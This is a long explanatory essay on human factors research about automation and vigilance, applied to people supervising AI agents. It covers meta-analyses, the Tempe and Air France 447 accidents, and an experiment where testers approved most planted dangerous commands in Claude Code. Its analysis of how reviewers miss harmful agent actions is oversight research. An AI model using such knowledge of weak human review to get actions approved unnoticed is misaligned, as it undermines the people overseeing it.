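Experiments like these are small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 of them in a meta-analysis. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation and had measured performance on the automated task, along with either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure.

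The degree of automation ranks systems by how much the machine does and how late in the task it acts, across four stages from gathering information to carrying out an action. Other things being equal, a medical system that recommends a treatment ranks above one that only makes a diagnosis. The ranking gives only an order, so it can't show that one system is twice as automated as another. It also can't compare a system that does a lot early in the task with one that does a little late, but none of the 18 experiments needed that comparison.

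For each experiment, the group then asked whether the ranking by automation matched the ranking by results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if every pair of conditions comes in the same order in both rankings, −1 if every pair comes in the opposite order, and about 0 if there is no pattern. These are the averages:

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
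| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

The p-value is the chance of an average at least this far in the predicted direction if automation made no difference. By that standard, the routine gain is well supported. The evidence for a loss after a failure is weaker, since five of the nine experiments found one, three found almost none, and one found the opposite. The p-value for situation awareness only just passes the usual threshold of .05, which matters because lost awareness is supposed to explain the rest. The evidence on workload is weaker than the table suggests, because the published p-value is .056 but the test statistic printed with it (t = −1.284 for 12 experiments) corresponds to about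 .11.

The averages in the meta-analysis also can't show how much worse recovery gets with more automation, only that it tends to get worse. The group ranked two conditions differently if the difference between them was statistically significant and treated them as tied if it wasn't, so a two-second delay and a wrecked system could count the same. This was reasonable, because few of the original papers reported how large their effects were.

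Its most influential finding is that the loss begins when automation selects actions as well as gathering or analysing information. In the experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −.90, against −.34 across all the experiments. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action forces a person to think the situation through, much as people remember words they came up with better than words they read. An analyst given a list of suspicious refunds has to understand them to decide which to remove, but can agree with an agent's recommendations without understanding them.

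This is plausible, but the −.90 is fragile. Six experiments crossed the boundary between analysis and choice, and only two of those measured performance after a return to manual control. Both came from the same Berlin research group, two of whose members also worked on the meta-analysis. One of the two studies, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), describes the common assumption that a medium degree of automation brings most of the benefits and still keeps people in the loop. The pooled results gave little support to that assumption, because they showed risk growing with each step, probably fastest when the machine starts choosing.

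### How rare failures have to be

A loss after failures can still be worth accepting if failures are rare enough. Let g be what the extra automation gains on a job that goes right, l the extra loss on a job that goes wrong, and p the share of jobs that go wrong (this p has nothing to do with the p-values above). The average benefit per job is (1 − p)g − pl, so more automation pays if

p < g/(g + l).

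Suppose delegating the report saves the analyst one hour compared with supervising the agent. When the agent fails, the analyst spends fifty more hours than under supervision, because they find the failure late and have to reconstruct the work and send corrections to everyone who received the report. Then g = 1 and l = 50, and the limit is 1/51, or about 2%. With one failure in a hundred reports, delegating saves 99 hours and loses 50, but with three failures it saves 97 and loses 150.

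The tolerable failure rate depends heavily on l, the extra loss when a report goes wrong. If the analyst always finds the mistake before anyone else sees the report, l might be four hours, and delegating saves time overall as long as fewer than one report in five goes wrong. A company can therefore gain as much by reducing the loss from each failure as by making failures rarer. In the lumberjack effect, however, g and l rise together, because handing over one more stage of the work saves more time but leaves the person with more to reconstruct after a failure. The tolerable failure rate may therefore fall just as people become comfortable delegating.

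The analyst also needs to know whether p is below the limit. Being 95% confident that the failure rate was under 2% would take about 150 reports in a row without a failure. At one report a quarter, that is about 37 years. A company whose agents write 150 reports a week could do this in one week, but only if someone checks every report thoroughly and nobody changes the agent in the meantime.

The formula also uses averages, which are better suited to lost hours than to disasters. A shop can absorb fifty lost hours, but if a loss closes the shop, there will be no later successes to offset it.

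### Eight crews and a stuck valve

If l is close to zero for people who know their job well, then almost any gain justifies more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, suspected that the loss might be largely a product of the laboratory. Only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. One used airline pilots, one used air traffic controllers, and two used military personnel, one group of whom did a task outside their expertise. Of the four, only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation.

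Jamieson and Skraaning then reported an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews worked in a full-plant simulator with a computer system that helped them carry out written procedures. Each crew used the system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was fully manual. While they tested the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The procedure system couldn't continue, and the crew had to realise what was wrong and close a second valve to block the leak. Later, another disturbance and then an emergency shutdown of the reactor made the faulty valve relevant again.

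Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should cope worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no difference in how well crews coped or in their workload, and situation awareness even rose with automation.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant had failed, but the procedure system never broke down or gave wrong advice. A working tool for managing faults might well help people manage this one. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether gains in normal operation came with losses elsewhere. Eight crews per condition may also have been too few to reveal a difference.

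Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the study compared their ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Contrary to this measure, the crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these reports too readily.

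In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis much more statistical power, and the differences in response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = .78 and .70). This largely answers the complaint about eight crews. It doesn't answer the complaint about the valve, because the larger sample still consists of the wrong kind of failure.

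The simulator results are best read as evidence about trained crews handling a fault in the plant with a tool that still works. More automation did no visible harm in that case. How professionals cope when the tool itself fails remains largely untested, and applying the −.337 to them means extrapolating from students.

### What counts as a failure

The argument about the valve became one about what "failure" means. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to argue that researchers defined failure too narrowly. In laboratory studies, the automation usually just stops or gives a wrong answer for no reason the participant could discover, but in real accidents it has often done what its designers intended, in circumstances they hadn't foreseen.

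In 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter began to show a height below zero. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it is designed to do just before touchdown. The aircraft slowed, stalled and crashed short of the runway. Whether this was a failure of the automation depends on whether the altimeter counts as part of it.

Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification that counts both cases. It separates simple faults, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from failures of the wider system, such as a sensor that feeds bad data to a sound program. It also includes breakdowns between people and machines, for example when the automation enters a mode its user doesn't know about.

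The journal's fifteen commentaries didn't settle the matter. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that specialists in human performance should concentrate on what the display shows the crew, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) offers a complementary classification that draws on an older distinction between acting by skill, by rule and from knowledge. Erin Chiou doubted that a list of failure types would do much to show directly how to prevent failures, but thought it could help people find hazards when they test a system.

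Chiou's modest use for the list is probably the right one for AI agents, which can spoil the quarterly report in all of these ways. The agent may crash halfway through. It may work perfectly on an accounts export that already contains every refund twice. Or it may mention the duplicates in a log the analyst doesn't know about. The crash most resembles the failures in most of the experiments, but it is the least worrying because the analyst knows at once that there is no report. With the bad export, the analyst gets twelve finished pages and no sign that anything is wrong.

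The experiments behind the −.337 leave a serious gap in the evidence. The automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task, so the experiments measured how well people take over when they mostly don't have to discover the problem themselves. The analyst may find discovering a problem harder than taking over.

### Moving targets and quarterly reports

Agents that write reports or repair websites act at all four stages, so they are well past the point where the meta-analysis found the greatest losses. An agent that picks each step is also past that point, even if the user has to approve the step. A user who wants to stay on the safer side would have the agent find the suspicious refunds and set out the evidence, but would decide what to do about them before seeing a recommendation.

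The losses may be smaller in office work that can wait, because the experiments used tasks that run in real time. The boxes kept moving while the students worked out what was happening, and Endsley and Kiris measured the harm as slower decisions. An analyst can take an extra twenty minutes to understand a half-finished report without making the report worse.

But the analyst still has to rebuild the understanding that the agent's work made unnecessary, and may not do so even with time available. The students in the simulator had to act or the next target would get through, but nothing forces an analyst with a fluent report and a plausible note about refunds to go back to the accounts. Some agents also work in real time. When the shop's agent deploys a bad fix, customers keep placing orders while the programmer reads the logs, so the programmer's situation is much more like the students' than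 the analyst's is.

Even in 2025 and 2026, few experiments can measure what people lose as AI agents do more. Researchers would have to vary how much the same agent does, make it fail, and measure how well its users recover. Comparing people who have an AI assistant with people who don't shows the effect of having one, but not how that effect changes as the assistant does more.

The quarterly report would make a good test. Researchers could give one group of analysts only the agent's list of suspicious refunds, a second group the list and the agent's recommendations, and a third the finished report. They would plant the same duplicate refunds in everyone's accounts, tell half of each group that something was wrong, and record how long people took and which errors they missed. They would also give some people a deadline and others unlimited time. If the third group did worst only under the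 deadline, most of the loss would come from working in real time, and an office could avoid much of it by pausing the agent while people checked its work. If the third group did worst even with unlimited time, pausing the agent would not be enough.

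## Watching for rare errors

Pausing an agent helps only if someone suspects that its work needs checking. Nearly everything the analyst's agent does is right, but it may count the refunds twice, and the analyst would have to find that error among forty permission prompts or in twelve finished pages.

People often miss rare errors for three reasons. Attention fades during a long watch. Someone who has seen nothing go wrong for months reasonably expects nothing to go wrong today. And people who supervise machines usually have other work to do. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others. For example, a break restores attention, but a rested reviewer still has good reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless.

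### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had observers watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps for two hours and report when it occasionally took a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies on the work of tank crews, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly.

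Later experiments repeated the finding so often that the fall in detection of rare signals during a watch has a name, the vigilance decrement. In many studies the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories where a signal came about every two minutes. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one of them, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

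Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so telling staff to check more carefully after a missed error may not help.

### Seeing less or reporting less

A drop in detections looks like a loss of attention, but it can also come from a change of standard. An observer who half-saw the pointer jump has to decide whether to report it. From about 1963, psychologists separated the two with signal detection theory, which also counts false alarms. It measures sensitivity, meaning how well the observer tells signals from everything else, as

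d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of signals that the observer reports, F is the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake, and z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

Suppose an observer at first reports 80% of signals and 10% of non-signals, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. An hour later the observer reports 60% of signals and 3% of non-signals, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13. The observer now misses twice as many signals, but only because of a greater reluctance to report them, and can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, d′ would have fallen to 1.53, which would be a loss of sensitivity.

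Two studies applied the theory to long watches in 1963 and reached different conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter standard for reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that observers became less sensitive to them. Researchers still disagree. *Vigilance and Target Detection* leans towards the stricter standard and limits real losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events. Observers may learn how rare signals are and want more evidence before they report one. The 2025 review adds that someone who looks away or daydreams misses signals and raises no false alarms for a while, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of a stricter standard and lower sensitivity.

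Wanting more evidence when signals are rare is often sensible. Let p be the share of events that are real signals, M the cost of missing one, and A the cost of a false alarm. An observer who wants the lowest average cost should report a signal only when the evidence is at least

(1 − p)/p × A/M

times as likely with a signal as without one. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, and missing it costs ten times as much as a needless objection, the evidence for harm should be about ten to one. If missing it costs ten thousand times as much, odds of one to a hundred are enough, and the reviewer should object on the slightest suspicion.

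Expecting to find nothing wrong justifies a light check only when an error would do little harm. But a reviewer learns how often the agent goes wrong (p) much faster than how much harm its errors can do (M). After a thousand prompts, the analyst has a fair idea of p, but a seriously harmful mistake may not have happened yet.

### The gauges that a computer was watching

Mackworth's clock had no automation, but later experiments added it. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports tests of 40 people in a role like that of a pilot whose instruments are monitored by a computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main experiment, which involved 24 adults. Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while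 a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range.

Sixteen of these faults occurred every ten minutes, and the computer missed some of them. When it did, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. In one group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period for half of the participants, and 9 for the other half. In the second group, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

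The groups didn't differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In each of the eleven later blocks, people whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of its failures. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people whose computer had constant reliability stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring. The constant-reliability group improved but didn't catch up with the other group.

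Whether the constant computer caught 14 faults or 9 in every ten minutes made no difference to how well people found the ones it missed, even though the worse computer left them seven to find instead of two. This surprised Parasuraman and colleagues. At least within this range, the number of failures therefore mattered less than whether the computer gave people a reason to revise their opinion of it. The proposed explanation is that people form a view of a machine early on and stop testing it if nothing changes.

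The researchers called this complacency, which is a little unfair because participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. But both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between the groups.

The 1993 paper also reports that people who had only the gauges to watch caught the computer's failures very efficiently, and that it no longer mattered whether its reliability varied. This is the best evidence for treating the three causes separately. If fading attention or a settled expectation had been enough to hide the failures, these people would have missed them too. People missed the failures when they had both a settled expectation and other tasks to watch.

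A computer that fails every few minutes is much less reliable than most machines people supervise. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours. No laboratory can test that directly, since a participant would have to watch for more than a thousand years to see one failure. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still do harm at 99% reliability or higher, but they had no results above 87.5%.

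### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to drive itself. During tests, however, an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and intervene in emergencies, which are roughly the duties of a Level 2 driver. The last six seconds went as follows, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

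| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects an object by radar and classifies it as a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classifies it as "other", then switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies it as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
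| 1.5 | Classifies it as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies it as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back emergency braking for one second | Looks up, about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the wheel |

The system had detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

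Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In signal detection terms, it had set a strict standard for the machine and relied on the person to catch what the machine missed. But the system gave no warning when the delay began, so the person had to be watching already.

The car's operator was not keeping her eyes on the road. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing had happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

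Fading attention explains little of this, because the operator was attending to something else. Expectation probably explains more. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She still seems to have been able to react when asked, because about nineteen minutes before the crash she took control within three seconds of the system signalling that it was disengaging. In the last six seconds, the system's only request for help came 0.2 seconds before impact.

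The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also blamed Uber. Five months earlier, the company had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the video from the cameras that faced the operators. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her path. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

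Streaming television is a more deliberate lapse than missing a double step on a dial. A single crash also can't show how common this behaviour is, so ordinary drivers are a better guide.

### Nudging the wheel

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, describes a month-long study of everyday driving. Drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something else with their hands and eyes when they used Volvo's Pilot Assist than when they drove without help.

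In a second IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 19,300 kilometres with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every five kilometres (Malay Mail, 2024). They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating.

These drivers had learned what the car could measure. A nudge shows that a hand is near the wheel, but the driver may not be paying attention. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, attributed the behavior to training, since a system that accepts a nudge every few seconds as proof of attention teaches drivers to nudge the wheel that often. An AI agent's permission prompt has the same weakness, because a click on "approve" doesn't show that the user considered the request.

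Letting drivers do some of the steering may help keep them engaged. The IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which drivers whose cars let them make small corrections without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. This evidence is weaker than the driving studies because it relies on what people say they would do, and people who choose different cars may differ in other ways.

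This research may also become outdated quickly. The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) points out that earlier studies mostly used the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers who were new to the car. Phone checks and warnings also measure inattention rather than missed hazards. A driver can look at a phone many times without missing a hazard, as the operator in Tempe did until the second lap.

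### One dangerous prompt per tester

One experiment on AI agents did count how often people missed a dangerous command. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can show a permission prompt before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, for which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

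The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both caught another 137 and both missed 110. If each tester had reviewed whatever the check let through, the number caught would have risen from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers would have added almost nothing as a second safeguard, because they missed 110 of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

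Detection also fell during sessions, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like Mackworth's decline, but observers in the classic experiments began by catching most of the signals. Fading attention might explain why detection fell, but it can't explain why these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they'd had much time to get tired.

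The obvious explanations for the misses are that the testers had coding to finish and didn't expect a dangerous command, since the earlier prompts were presumably routine. But some testers may have read the command carefully and not realised it was dangerous. Anthropic reports no comparison group that knew to look for dangerous commands. If such a group had caught 95%, the problem would be attention. If it had caught only 40%, much of the problem would be that people couldn't recognise a dangerous command, which neither breaks nor fewer prompts would fix.

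Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the decline may reflect differences between testers, since those who had already handled fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest anyway.

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way, but the figure for people doing their own work could be higher or lower. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so they had nothing of their own at risk and little sense of which commands were normal there. The programmer with a live shop to protect might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the programmer may already have approved thousands of prompts.

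Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying its decision to replace most prompts with the automatic check by default. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check in the experiment. Without one, a high catch rate is hard to interpret, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that constant requests for approval won't keep people safe, but points out that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

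### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of them may well be clicking by reflex, but the approval rate is little evidence of it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless.

With p now standing for the share of requests that are harmful, H for the share of harmful requests that the user rejects, and F for the share of harmless ones that the user rejects, the approval rate is

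(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H).

Very different reviewers can produce the same result:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests (p) | Harmful requests rejected (H) | Harmless requests rejected (F) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| As poor as the testers | 1% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 97% |
| Clicks at random | Any share | 3% | 3% | 97% |

To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful. The experimenters knew because they had planted the harmful ones, so their count of 143 catches out of 1,053 is better evidence than any number of approvals from real users.

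The same caution applies to another of Anthropic's figures. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic reads this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, because users see a plan before they have turned to something else, it is usually in ordinary language, and one decision covers the whole job.

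But plans may also need changing more often. A command to run the tests is hardly ever wrong, while a plan can be sound and still not be what the user had in mind. A user may reject a plan just to have the third step done first. So users could reject thirteen times as many plans as commands even if they paid the same attention to both.

The rejection rates can't show which explanation is right, though the two probably work together. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent. If plans often need changing, users who read them often find something to fix, which gives them a reason to keep reading. A fair test would plant the same mistake in both places. The agent could propose to count the refunds twice in a plan for half the analysts and in a single prompt for the others, and the experimenters could compare how often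 each group objected.

### The strain of checking

A reviewer could, in principle, overcome all of this by treating every prompt as possibly dangerous, but there is some evidence that such close monitoring is tiring. Hendrick's *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* describes a survey of nearly 1,500 full-time workers across various industries, roles and levels of seniority, published in March 2026 by a team at the Boston Consulting Group. Those who had to monitor AI closely reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose work with AI was less demanding.

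The team used "AI brain fry" to mean a state of exhaustion in which people struggle to focus and take longer to decide. Among people who used AI at work, 14% said they had experienced it, rising to more than a quarter in marketing and operations. People with brain fry made major errors 39% more often. But people who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks reported less burnout.

A survey like this compares different people at one moment, so it can't show that close monitoring caused the strain. Employers may assign monitoring to people who already have the hardest jobs, and tired people may remember their work as more demanding. But the link between monitoring and strain is consistent with older research. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, by Sellen and Horvitz, puts vigilance first among its lessons from aviation for AI and cites evidence that jobs that are mostly monitoring are stressful and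 bad for people's health.

If close monitoring is tiring, people have a good reason to stop even when they don't trust the agent. The approval button makes this easy, because nobody else can tell a careful approval from a careless one.

### Prompts that wait and pages that look finished

Of the three causes, fading attention carries over least to AI agents. Mackworth's pointer jumped and moved on, and the drifting gauges corrected themselves after ten seconds, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss the signal for good. But a permission prompt usually stays on the screen until somebody answers it, so the analyst can look away for five minutes and still read all of it.

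Reading prompts and reports is also more complicated than watching a pointer, and laboratory results for complicated tasks are mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one set of experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout. People who supervise agents may show a similar pattern and miss a lot from the beginning.

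People who supervise AI agents, like those who monitor automated cars and aircraft, come to expect that nothing is wrong, and better agents will strengthen that expectation. Both groups also have competing tasks, which are harder to remove from office work than from a laboratory. Parasuraman and colleagues could fix the problem by letting people watch the gauges and do nothing else. An analyst who only watched the agent would catch more errors but save little time by using it.

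The older experiments suggest ways to make prompts work better. People detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. If the agent asked the analyst only about actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing the draft to investors, prompts would come more slowly and a larger share of them would matter. A company could also plant false prompts and immediately tell people whether they caught them. Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, and people who practise with frequent signals later do better when signals are rare.

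Sellen and Horvitz recall a more radical idea from the early days of autopilots, when some specialists asked whether the computer should monitor the pilot instead. A spelling checker already works this way. The analyst could merge the tables by hand and have the agent look for duplicates. This would keep the analyst familiar with the accounts and leave the tedious watching to a machine that doesn't get bored. But avoiding the merge may have been the analyst's reason for using an agent.

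None of these experiments tested whether people could find a planted error in a long document written by an agent, so they are weaker evidence about checking the twelve finished pages. The gauges showed a pointer out of place, but a report that counts refunds twice can have correct grammar, tidy charts and totals that add up. The vigilance experiments do show that people detect less when they don't know where a signal will appear, and a report could be wrong anywhere. An analyst who compares the refund total with the accounts before reading the report has at least one place to look.

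## Taking back control: how much time and context a person needs

Suppose the analyst compares the refund total with the accounts and finds that the agent has counted the refunds twice. The report is still wrong, and the analyst now has to take over work that the agent was doing. A handover like this has four steps. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. The handover succeeds if

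t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

where T is the time budget, the time between the signal to take over and the moment when nobody can prevent the harm any longer. In Tempe, the car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, so a driver who relied on the alert had no chance.

The formula oversimplifies handovers. People sometimes act before they understand the situation, and a hasty action can reduce T by making the harm happen sooner. Both happened in the best-known accident to follow an autopilot disconnection.

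### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, it was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, one flying and one monitoring. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators (BEA), uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

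Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

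| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The flying pilot says "I have the controls" and starts to raise the nose |
| 0:05 | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 0:45 | The monitoring pilot starts calling the captain |
| 0:46 | The stall warning returns and sounds for 54 seconds, while the flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose further |
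| 1:37 | The captain comes back, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

A loud alarm alerted the crew to the disconnection at once, and the flying pilot acted within seconds, but they were slower to understand what was happening. Both pilots remarked on the missing speed readings, but neither called for Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which essentially meant holding a suitable pitch and thrust. They never agreed on a plan, and nobody in the cockpit identified the stall.

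Doing very little would have been safer. Even in the backup mode, the controls held the aircraft roughly level, and the pilot needed only gentle corrections to keep the wings from tipping. Thrust was slightly too low for level flight, so someone had to correct it soon, but there was no reason to climb. The flying pilot's inputs sent the aircraft up at as much as 7,000 feet a minute, which used up its speed, and in less than a minute it was outside the range of conditions in which it could fly. The crew's first actions largely determined how much time they had, whereas in a car that usually depends on the obstacle ahead.

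### What the handover caused

The handover itself best explains the rough first inputs. The autopilot had been correcting for turbulence, and when it disconnected, the aircraft rolled by more than eight degrees in two seconds. The flying pilot had to steady it at night, with controls that now responded differently in roll, and without knowing why the autopilot had disconnected. He had also never practised flying by hand at that height, which the next section discusses. BEA thinks surprise would have been natural in any crew and that the excessive first pull on the controls is fairly easy to understand.

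It finds his continued pulling much harder to understand, and here the warnings and displays probably did more harm than the handover. The aircraft's computers had detected the disagreement between the speeds, but the crew's screens showed a string of messages about its consequences and none about the disagreement itself. A separate alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning. When that warning came, guidance bars on the pilots' displays indicated that the nose should go up slightly.

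Later the stall warning became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered it, so it stopped while the stall was at its worst. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

Training contributed too. The co-pilots had practised stalls in the simulator only at low altitude, and they knew the warning was coming. Their exercise on unreliable airspeed had not included the flood of messages. The flying pilot may also have remembered a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off and kept to it at 38,000 feet, where it was useless.

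BEA also compared the accident with seventeen similar events involving other crews, the closest thing in the report to a controlled comparison. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse and rarely called for the airspeed procedure, and many thought the stall warning made no sense. But known events of this kind had not led to significant departures from the flight path, so a surprising handover, a confusing display and a neglected procedure were not enough to crash an aircraft. Air France 447 differed in that the pilot kept making a large nose-up input and nobody effectively corrected it.

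The captain's return was a second handover, and it failed because he lacked context. He had more flying hours than either co-pilot, but he had missed the crucial 97 seconds. The altitude was still close to what it had been when he left, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and had "tried everything". He would have had to question them about the sequence of events to understand the situation, and there was no time. The BEA thinks that by then only a crew with a very good grasp of the situation could perhaps have recovered control.

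### How quickly drivers react

Researchers have used simulators to study how thousands of drivers take back control. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Take-over time runs from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention.

The studies reported 520 average take-over times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. The standard deviation understates how much individual drivers differ, because it measures only the spread among group averages. Conditions with slower averages also had a wider spread among drivers (a correlation of .82), which matters because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash.

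To isolate causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 seconds |
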